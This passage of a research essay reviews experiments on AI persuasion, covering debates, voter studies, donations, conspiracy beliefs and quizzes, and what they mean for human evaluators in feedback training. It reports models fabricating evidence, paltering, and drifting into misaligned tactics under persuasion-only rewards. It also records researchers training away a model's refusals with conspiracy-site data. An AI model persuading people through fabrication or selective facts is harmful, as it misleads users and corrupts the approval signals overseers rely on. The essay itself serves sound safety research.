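The experts competed for cash bonuses of £1,000, and the canvassers also earned £140 an hour, but AI was more persuasive in every comparison. In the first two experiments, AI moved people 13.9 points on average relative to the control group. In the third, the canvassers moved people 6.9 points, about half as much as AI did.

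Human skill made a modest difference. AI's lead over world-class debaters was 3.6 points smaller than its lead over random laypeople, but still more than 3.6 points. The canvassers, who had thousands of conversations' experience, did about as well as the tournament winners, who were amateurs. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

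Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 elite debaters a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The AI still led the coached debaters by 4.1 points. Its lead over uncoached debaters was 4.6 points by one estimate and 6.0 by another that treats the AI separately in each experiment, so coaching narrowed the gap by somewhere between half a point and two points. The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

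The researchers estimated an effect for each of the 318 human persuaders in the first two experiments, and none of the estimates exceeded AI's average. They estimated a typical spread of only about 0.7 points between persuaders of the same class. But each elite debater held only about 18 conversations, which is not many for identifying a rare talent, so the result is stronger evidence about debaters as a group than about the best debater.

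The format may have favored AI. The chat window blocked copying and pasting, to keep people from using AI-written text, and human persuaders could not start typing while they waited for a reply. Someone who works from prepared scripts would have lost time. The canvassers were probably also more used to talking than typing. But the debaters and canvassers knew the issues beforehand, and their choice of approach does not seem to explain why they did worse. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the partner's values or careful listening than on facts, and AI still had a 6.0-point lead over those conversations.

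Dropouts do not explain AI's lead either. In the first two experiments, slightly fewer people left the AI and control conversations than the human ones, which could have skewed the comparison, but AI stayed ahead under worst-case assumptions about who had left. If participants were just telling researchers what they seemed to want to hear, they would presumably have done the same for human persuaders. Most of the effect had faded when researchers contacted participants again months later, though AI kept a small lead.

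### Persuading people to give money

The fourth experiment measured donations because people can change an attitude rating without giving anything up, and because earlier research had found that AI's effects on what people think and on what they do can be unrelated. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, a canvasser or a control AI, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children.

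The humans again had an apparent advantage, since the researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude was instructed to explain, with concrete facts, what an individual donation achieves. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 points, or 6.6 pence per person, and Claude raised them by 21.3 points. The difference of 14.7 points has a confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1.

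More people gave after talking to Claude than after talking to a canvasser (by 6.0 points), and those who gave also gave more (by 12.9 points). The difference in how many people gave can account for at most 6 points of the 14.7-point overall gap in giving, so most of the gap came from larger gifts.

Participants had only just received the money from the researchers, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller commitment than setting up a monthly payment. Still, giving money is a clearer sign of influence than a rating. The result also goes against the idea that AI is more persuasive than skilled people only on abstract policy questions where nobody has anything to lose.

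### Dialogues with voters

Persuasion is harder in real elections because people already have opinions about the candidates. Lin, Rand and colleagues ran experiments during three campaigns and published them in *Nature* in December 2025. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary by two political communication researchers who refereed the article, describes the American experiment. More than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI instructed to argue respectfully and factually for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants placed themselves between the two candidates on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

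Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the journal's press release, notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. The AI still moved them about 2 to 3 points on average toward the candidate it supported. The effect was larger among people who had opposed that candidate and in conversations about policy rather than personality. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points, roughly four times the effect of political advertising. The pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters less.

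The effects were larger where voters had less settled views. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* reports an average shift of ten points in Canada and Poland, where the AI argued for the main candidates in the 2025 national elections. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports about 1,500 participants in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. In Massachusetts, 501 people discussed a ballot measure on legalizing psychedelic drugs, and the shifts ranged from about 10 to 23 points depending on the group.

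In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, Lin and colleagues suggest that a few more facts could not add much because Americans had already heard so much about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. That seems right. The same kind of short conversation produced an effect of 3 points in one place and more than 20 in another, so it would be misleading to quote any one number as "the" persuasive effect of AI.

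Lin and colleagues also tested which parts of the conversations mattered. When they told the AI in Canada and Poland to argue without facts and evidence, it became much less persuasive. When they greatly reduced personalization in Poland, the effect did not change significantly. One referee objected that the prompt in the first test had also forbidden critical thinking and reason-based arguments, and called it "extremely lobotomizing". So the drop in persuasiveness may have come as much from making the model argue badly in general as from removing facts.

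The researchers then checked the AI's facts by running thousands of its statements through Perplexity, an AI search service, and having a politically balanced group of people rate accuracy as well. Most of the claims were accurate. But in all three countries the AI made more inaccurate claims when it argued for the right-leaning candidates, although its instructions to stick to the facts were the same. A model assigned to argue for one side can evidently make false claims even when no one asks it to.

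These experiments had no human persuaders, so they cannot show that AI did better than a skilled campaigner would have. Their results were compared with those of advertising in other studies, and a video ad cannot respond to the viewer. A different referee wrote that, after a correction for the many outcomes the researchers had tested, the effects "converge with earlier human-generated interventions". That argument is weaker than it sounds, because such a correction changes how confident one can be in an effect, not how large it is. The referee dropped the objection after further revisions. Even so, the experiments lack a direct comparison with people, so the claim that AI beats skilled people rests mainly on the contest with debaters and canvassers.

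### Speech, trust and high stakes

These experiments mostly measure how far paid volunteers shift their stated attitudes after a typed conversation with a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in their study could use voice, presence or standing with the audience, which good salesmen and trial lawyers rely on. But they cite recent studies in which video persuaded only slightly better than text, so the handicap may be smaller than one would guess.

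The absence of existing relationships is probably a bigger gap in the evidence. Messages from friends can be unusually effective, and people may trust their doctor more than a stranger. The researchers also did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians. The largest sum at stake was £1, so the results are weak evidence of how AI would compare with a skilled person when someone is deciding on an operation or a mortgage. People who never sign up for online studies may respond differently, and outside a paid study few would spend 14 minutes listening to an argument they had not asked for.

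Some of these limits matter less for human feedback than for elections. Like the study participants, paid evaluators are online workers who usually read a stranger's text in one sitting, and their pay guarantees some attention. But evaluators can often check an answer, which is rarely possible with an opinion on government policy.

One of the seven studies in the 2025 meta-analysis comes closer to that situation. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people were paid to do well on an online quiz while a persuader tried to steer them toward a right or wrong answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with a financial incentive to succeed. Claude was more persuasive both when it argued for right answers, which raised the quiz-takers' accuracy, and when it argued for wrong ones, which lowered it. Claude became less persuasive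 over repeated interactions, while the human persuaders did not.

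## What makes AI systems persuasive

Several things could explain why AI persuades better than skilled people. Models have grown larger, they can fit an argument to a person's profile, and they write far faster than anyone can type. Developers can also prompt or train them to persuade. Some of these causes operate whenever a model writes a long answer for an evaluator, but others matter only when someone is trying to change minds.

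Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured most of these causes in the same units in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). Their three experiments had 76,977 participants, some of whom took part more than once. British adults exchanged messages with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly varied the model, its instructions, its training and the information it had about the participant. On average, the models moved participants' views 9.4 points relative to the control group.

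| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training | 1.6 pp |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size | 3.5 pp |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 pp |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a bare instruction to persuade | 2.3 pp |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | 0.3 pp, possibly chance |
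| Reward model choosing each reply (open models) | 2.3 pp |
| Reward model choosing each reply (commercial models) | 0.6 pp |
| Conversation instead of a single 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 pp |

### Size, personal data and prompts

Larger models persuade better, but size matters less than what developers do to a model after its initial training. When the researchers gave open models of different sizes identical conversational training, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points to the persuasive effect. Among commercial models, which had been trained in different and undisclosed ways, the trend was too weak to distinguish from zero. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), both probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points. The researchers estimated that a model with a hundred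 times the computing power of the largest ones then available would be only 3.2 points more persuasive.

Persuasiveness also seems to differ between developers. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

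Personal data made little difference. The researchers tried giving the model a participant's initial opinion and reasons, training it on conversations that included such details, and letting a reward model use them to choose replies. No method added more than a point. Similarly, the corrected results of Salvi and colleagues' debates show that GPT-4's gain from personal data could be due to chance. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes a smaller experiment, led by the political scientist Lisa Argyle, in which customized arguments did no better than one basic argument. However, a model in conversation can respond to what the person has just written, so even the "unpersonalized" versions did some tailoring, and the experiments show that adding a demographic profile helps little beyond that.

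The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. The most effective told the model to present many facts and evidence, and it moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two techniques that human campaigners favor, did worse than the bare instruction. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing begins by drawing out the listener's views. These techniques may still work when people use them, since listeners could find an AI's empathy unconvincing.

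Removing facts from an AI's arguments changes how persuasive they are much more than adding facts does. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), Americans named a conspiracy theory they believed and discussed it with GPT-4, which tried to talk them out of it. Their confidence in the theory fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale, but by only 3.8 points when the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning and it used analogies, stories and emotional appeals. When they told it to inform people and not to persuade them, it built much less rapport but changed beliefs just as much.

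### Training a model to persuade

The reward model in the *Science* experiments worked much like the ones developers use in human-feedback training, except that it predicted changes of mind instead of approval. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations with recorded opinion changes, so that it could predict from the conversation so far how far a participant's opinion would move. At every turn of a new conversation, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies (20 in the last experiment), the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

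This method leaves the persuading model unchanged and gains only from differences between candidate replies. The highest of 12 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, so selection helps if replies vary in persuasiveness and the reward model can tell which are better. Commercial models probably gained less because their replies were more alike. Open models gained enough that Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, persuaded about as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

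Selecting for persuasion also reduced accuracy. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each of 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It counted 81% of the claims as accurate. Reward-model selection lowered this share by 2.2 percentage points in the open models. The share was 12.5 points lower for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the most persuasive model, than for the August 2024 version. When the researchers told the March version to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims counted as accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

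False claims do not seem to have made these models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The models probably made false claims because a model pushed to produce 25 supporting facts runs out of good ones. Still, in the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive, the AI moved people 15.9 points and made an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. That is about seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation.

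Full reinforcement learning goes further than selection because it changes the model itself. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for how far it shifted beliefs substantially increased misaligned tactics, including fabrication, because the reward did not distinguish honest methods from dishonest ones. Some of the fabrication was deception and some was ordinary error. A reward that also took tactics into account, together with explicit guidance on strategy and a better starting model, improved both honesty and persuasiveness. So how much accuracy a model loses when trained to persuade depends partly on what the developer rewards.

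Findings differ on which stage of training matters. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained a small open model in three steps and had 835 Americans read texts on ten issues. The model refused instructions to be more persuasive, so they first trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. They then trained it on examples of persuasive argument, and finally on pairs of arguments, to favor the one that had moved readers more. The second step raised attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the first. The third, which most resembles training on human preferences, added 0.03.

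In the *Science* experiments, by contrast, imitating good examples added almost nothing, but selecting by predicted effect helped. The starting points probably explain much of the difference. A model just trained on conspiracy websites can learn a lot from well-written arguments, while the chat models in the *Science* experiments could already argue competently. Dalmiere and colleagues also drew their examples and their pairs from the same data, so their model had little new to learn in the last step. I put more weight on the larger experiments, since in the smaller one even GPT-4's persuasive texts did no better than neutral ones.

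### Speed, length and the number of claims

In the 2026 contest with experts, AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether this difference explained AI's lead by giving some of the AI persuaders near-human targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per message.

Delaying the replies was easy, but models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the requested length every day to correct for earlier overshooting. For example, if a model had averaged 59 words over the first half of the experiment, they would ask for 43 in the second half. The final average was 55 words.

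Under these limits, AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters fell to zero (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limited AI still moved people nearly 10 points. Its conversations had as many turns as the unlimited AI's, so the lead did not disappear because people ended the conversations sooner.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the explanation is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. The limits cut that number from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment or of how well their partner understood them.

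The researchers then compared 13 conditions, covering different AI models and groups of human persuaders. The average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions. The fit was about as good among the human groups alone and among the AI versions alone. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. After adjusting for the number of claims, whether the persuader was human or AI made no reliable difference to persuasion.

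The correlation is striking, but it covers only 13 averages, and nobody assigned the number of claims at random. Conditions with more claims also differed in other ways, such as speed, length, preparation and the model used. Any feature that ranks the conditions in roughly the same order will also produce a high R². *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (UBC Science, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 made more arguments than human persuaders and wrote eight sentences to their two, but it also used longer words, agreed with people more often and was more pleasant to talk to.

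The debaters' own results don't quite fit the claim-density explanation either. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about 3 to about 4.6. The limited AI made about 12 claims and only tied with them. If the number of claims were all that mattered, it should have stayed ahead. In the analysis that includes the limited AI, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than their claim counts predicted, although this difference could be due to chance.

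Researchers compared the eight sets of instructions in the *Science* experiments and found that each additional claim went with 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the limited AI's persuasive effect by 7.5 points, but it fell by 4.2. Perhaps later claims add less than earlier ones, or the 0.30 figure includes the effects of other differences between the instructions.

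Costello and colleagues tested the effect of the number of claims more directly by telling GPT-4 to be as brief as it could while still being persuasive. It wrote half as many words and made 18 claims per conversation instead of 26, and belief in the conspiracy theories fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than the 10.9 in the standard version. If each claim added 0.30 points, the shorter version should have done about 2.6 points worse. The experiment could reliably detect only a loss of at least 6 or 7 points, but its result makes a loss of more than 1.5 points look unlikely. At least for conspiracy beliefs, relevant evidence seems to be essential, but a large amount of it may not be. Telling GPT-4 to avoid facts removed evidence, sources and reasoning together, so the experiment cannot show which of them people responded to.

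### Arguing back less

AI's advantage may also come partly from how people behave toward it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with a language model that took the opposite view. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person.

People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They also changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with an AI because they think its views are fixed. When they don't argue, they miss the reinforcement that comes from thinking of reasons for what they already believe.

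The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. The AI lost its advantage when participants received a one-way message. Tomaino gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to compare them with the effects of training or prompts.

Credibility may also play a part. Stanford University (2025) summarizes a study by Tormala and Lu in which people were more receptive to opposing messages when told that an AI had written them, because they considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading. In the conspiracy experiments, the dialogues were somewhat more effective for people who trusted AI more, but people with low trust still changed their beliefs considerably. Costello and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the dialogues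 worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert. The AI label therefore probably adds to the effect of the content, more on matters of taste than on matters of fact.

Reduced arguing also makes the speed and length experiment harder to interpret. Participants rated the limited AI 7.5 points more humanlike than the unlimited one. If people argue more with someone who seems human, that could explain some of the limited AI's lost persuasiveness. The longer pauses may also have given people time to think of objections. Both effects would reduce AI's lead even if the number of claims made no difference.

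### Implications for evaluators reading long, fact-dense answers

The main consequence of training is that human approval can indicate different quality from one version of a model to the next. One update to GPT-4o made it several points more persuasive and noticeably less accurate, with no increase in size. A developer who had measured evaluators' true and false approval rates on the old version would need to measure them again on the new one. Hiding evaluators' personal details from the model would do little to protect them from being persuaded.

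Answers that make many claims are hard to check. An evaluator with a few minutes cannot verify 22 claims, and reading the answer through may reveal no errors even if 30% of them are false. At that rate, checking three claims at random would find at least one false claim about two times in three. Random choice matters because the claims an answer emphasizes may be its best supported. One false claim doesn't make the conclusion wrong, but it is evidence about the answer that doesn't depend on how convincing the answer sounds.

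Hackenburg and colleagues' data fit three explanations for why the number of claims matters, and what else would help depends on which of them apply. First, each claim may add a little to the case, and long answers would then deserve some of their extra approval if the claims are true. Second, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular reader finds compelling. Evaluators could then name the claim that decided their verdict and check it. Third, readers may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Padding would then earn approval, and a developer could detect this by having evaluators rate the same answer at two lengths.

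Speed probably matters less to evaluators than it did to people in the chat experiments, because someone reading a finished answer can stop and think. Shortening answers would help only partly, because 55-word messages were still as persuasive as a coached debater's, and some good answers need to be longer.

Evaluators also know they are judging an AI. Those who rate a finished answer have no one to argue with, so the tendency to argue less with AI should affect them less than evaluators who chat with a model before scoring it. But people who cannot reply may not think of objections at all. Asking evaluators to write down their best objection before they give a score might restore some of their resistance, though none of these experiments tested this on rating tasks. For evaluators who do chat with the model, Tomaino's results suggest that simply telling them it can change its answer when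 challenged may help.

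## Whether AI persuasion favors true claims over false ones

More persuasive models could make human approval a better guide to quality if true positions are easier to argue for than false ones (a "truth advantage").

The truth advantage has to be large for that to happen. Suppose persuasion turns a share a of the rejections of good outputs into approvals, and a share b of the rejections of bad ones. If evaluators would otherwise approve a share T of good outputs and F of bad ones, an approval stays as strong a sign of quality as before only if

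a ÷ b ≥ T(1 − F) ÷ [F(1 − T)]

With the earlier rates of 80% and 30%, the right side is 9.3, so for approval to remain equally strong evidence of quality, persuasion would have to work more than nine times as well on the rejected good outputs as on the rejected bad ones. This is because competent evaluators reject 20 in 100 good outputs and 70 in 100 bad ones, which gives persuasion far more bad outputs to work on. Rejections are easier to improve, since a rejection becomes stronger evidence that an output is bad whenever persuasion works better on good outputs than on bad ones. Counting both kinds of verdict, if persuasion wins approval for 20% of the rejected bad outputs, it has to do so for slightly more than half of the rejected good ones to preserve the 0.19 bits of information.

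### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In the first large experiments, AI argued only for the true side. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) had GPT-4 Turbo try to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. The model condensed each theory into one sentence, participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and the model then answered their evidence over three rounds of messages. A control group chatted with the model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats.

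Participants' confidence in their theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. This drop of about a fifth persisted two months later. Everyone in the analysis accepted their theory at the start, so the result can also be expressed as approvals. After the conversation, 27% of the treated participants in the first experiment had dropped below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group, so the dialogue cut acceptance of mostly false claims from about 98% to 73%. It worked on theories about the 2020 election and COVID-19, and it lowered confidence even among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview, though by only 5.8 points.

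A professional fact-checker rated 128 of the model's claims and found 127 true and one misleading. The model did not need falsehoods to persuade, but it was arguing for the true side, where there was little reason to use them.

In 1.2% of cases, participants named a theory that was true, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control experiments, which left the model with the false side to argue. Talking to the model did not significantly change these participants' belief, and the effect differed by about 21 points from the effect on false theories. This gap suggests a large advantage for truth, but it rests on roughly two dozen people, and the model may have conceded that the theories were true instead of arguing against them and failing to persuade.

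The article has since needed correction. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that their public dataset contained stray rows from a coding error. The article's data archive, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), was corrected in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the reduction is still about 20%.

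Replications give better reason for confidence than the corrected files do. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). A separate team had similar success with theories about health (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*). Members of the original team also found the effect for antisemitic theories (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*) and among people who thought the AI was human (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*).

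A true position should be harder to argue for when little evidence is available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran the dialogues within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Belief fell by about 7 points relative to an unrelated chat in both cases, and by about 6 points relative to reading a list of the known facts. Almost nothing was public about the man who shot at Trump, and in those dialogues the AI relied less on evidence and more on pointing out how little anyone knew. Both effects were about half as large as in the 2024 study, which fits the idea that plentiful evidence helps the true side, although the participants and theories also differed.

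### Talking people into them

To measure a truth advantage, researchers have to let the AI argue for false theories as hard as it argues against them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it between 25 and 75. The researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue against the theory ("debunking") or for it ("bunking"), and in three of the experiments they allowed it to invent evidence. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so the debunking AI was nearly always on the true side.

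The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all safeguards removed. Debunking conspiracy theories lowered belief by 12.1 points, and arguing for them raised it by 13.6. The difference in size could easily be due to chance. Ordinary GPT-4o produced almost the same result in the second experiment, with a fall of 12.9 points and a rise of 11.9, and it tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. One participant suspected that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior. Their confidence rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence.

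Participants also thought better of the AI that misled them. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of the bunking AI's arguments 4.11 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.84 for the debunking AI's. They said the bunking AI told them more that was new to them, and they found it more collaborative. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after bunking. Participants considered the two AIs about equally unbiased. If the ratings are normally distributed, the misleading AI would get the higher rating for argument strength in about 59 of 100 random pairings. A reward model trained on those ratings would learn to prefer the misleading AI.

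Participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so bunking confirmed their suspicions while debunking challenged them. This may explain much of the debunking AI's lower ratings, and it limits what the ratings show about truth and falsehood as such. Sycophancy poses a similar problem for thumbs-up data. One sentence in the article, on a pooled analysis of all four experiments, reports higher ratings for the debunking AI. That is probably a slip, because the abstract, the discussion and the first two experiments all report the opposite.

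The fourth experiment used newer models with their standard safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points when bunking and lowered it by 17.1 when debunking. The figures were 20.9 and 18.5 for Grok 4, and 16.1 and 25.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude and Grok thus changed belief more when bunking, and Gemini changed it more when debunking. Claude raised belief the most even though a smaller share of its claims supporting the theories were false (41%, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini). Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this agrees with the earlier finding that telling a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive.

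When instructed to promote the false theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations, and belief in it fell by 14 points on average. So a developer can build a model whose persuasion favors true claims, even if people are not inherently easier to persuade of true claims than false ones.

### Where the true side did better

The averages don't show how differently belief changed in the two groups. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group moved at least 40 points in the AI's direction, compared with 7% in the bunking group. Bunking persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, while debunking persuaded fewer people but led more of them to abandon the theory.

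Suppose an evaluator approves an argument only if it moves them by 40 points or more. They would then approve 16% of arguments for the true side and 7% of arguments for the false side, so if half of all arguments are for the true side, 70% of the approved ones would be. An evaluator who approves after any small movement would get almost none of this benefit. This is a reason to ask evaluators whether an answer changed their mind completely, not only whether they found it convincing.

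I would be cautious about the 40-point result, though. The researchers looked for it after seeing the data, and the scale left more room for large falls than for large rises. Participants started at 55 on average, and anyone who started above 60 could not rise by 40 points.

Corrections also worked. After the bunking conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information, and a new AI conversation rebutted its specific false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who had reached 99 on the chemical-spraying theory finished at 10. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave the debunking group a corrective conversation too, and the debunking effect survived. False beliefs were thus easier to undo than true ones, which gave truth some advantage, although this depended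 on a second AI arguing the other side. Evaluators in ordinary rating tasks do not get a second conversation or a message saying they may have been misled.

The largest asymmetry was in what people said they would post online. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the share willing to post in favor of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After bunking, it rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and neither increase was statistically significant. The asymmetry held even among people whose private belief had not moved toward the AI's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful when a false statement could damage their reputation. If so, evaluators might approve fewer bad outputs when their names are attached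 to their verdicts, but the experiments did not ask participants to evaluate work.

### Telling a model to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and no longer allowed it to invent evidence. Debunking worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points. Bunking raised belief by only 4.6 points, roughly a third of its earlier effect.

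Part of the drop came from the 15% of bunking conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed, often because it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. But bunking was also weaker when the model complied, with 64% of the effect it had without the instruction.

The remaining effect matters more for checking answers. The share of false claims among the bunking AI's arguments fell from 23% to 6%, but the AI could still mislead by paltering, which means choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Even in the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third.

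An evaluator who checked three claims at random in each answer would find a false one in about 54% of answers if 23% of the claims were false, but in only about 17% if 6% were. Checking individual claims therefore protects well against fabrication but poorly against paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. An evaluator also has to ask whether the claims, if true, support the conclusion, and what the answer has left out.

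### Right and wrong answers on a quiz

Conspiracy theories are an imperfect substitute for the outputs that evaluators judge, because few people can settle them in ten minutes. The quiz experiments in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* are a closer match. Participants answered ten two-option questions covering trivia, illusions and forecasts, and the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer on each one. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful, and they were not allowed to search the web.

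People who worked alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly. Accuracy was 12.2 points higher when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer and 15.1 points lower when it argued for the wrong one. Paid human persuaders moved accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction. A second experiment used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. DeepSeek raised accuracy by 8.3 points when arguing for right answers and lowered it by 17.5 when arguing for wrong ones.

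These results become approval rates when agreement with a right answer counts as a true approval and agreement with a wrong one counts as a false approval. Someone who gets 70% right alone would agree with 70% of right suggestions and 30% of wrong ones. The table is based on the assumption that half of the suggestions are right, and its values of d′, the measure of discrimination, come from the average rates.

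| Condition | True approval rate | False approval rate | Approved answers that are right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, first experiment | 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.06 |
| Human persuader | 78% | 38% | 67% | 1.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 45% | 65% | 1.06 |
| Alone, second experiment | 75% | 25% | 75% | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 84% | 42% | 66% | 1.18 |

Claude made quiz takers more willing to agree without changing how well they told right answers from wrong ones. DeepSeek made them more willing to agree and also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With either model, the answers they approved were less likely to be right than the ones they had picked alone.

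Claude corrected 41% of the errors people would have made alone and reversed 22% of their correct answers, a truth advantage of about two to one. The losses were still larger than the gains because people were already right most of the time on their own, which left less room for improvement than for harm. By the formula at the start of this section, the advantage would have needed to be about 5.5 to one for an approval to keep its meaning.

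Counting directly how often quiz takers chose the answer the persuader was pushing gives somewhat different rates. Claude succeeded 89% of the time with right answers and 46% with wrong ones, while human persuaders succeeded 85% and 35% of the time. The conclusion is the same, since an answer accepted from Claude would be right 66% of the time and one accepted from a person 71% of the time. Claude's advantage over people was larger for wrong answers than for right ones.

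### What listeners notice

True claims could still have an advantage if people caught false ones as they read them, but participants in the 2026 contest with debaters and canvassers mostly didn't. Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccuracy therefore accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in that suspicion. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. The number of accurate claims also predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, as one would expect if the false ones were persuading people too.

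Friendliness may make this worse. In an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

People may also miss errors because of confident wording, since a model can sound certain about anything. In the quiz, Claude used more words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" than people did, and this statistically accounted for part of its lead. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI used fewer such words than people and was still more persuasive, so sounding certain is probably not essential.

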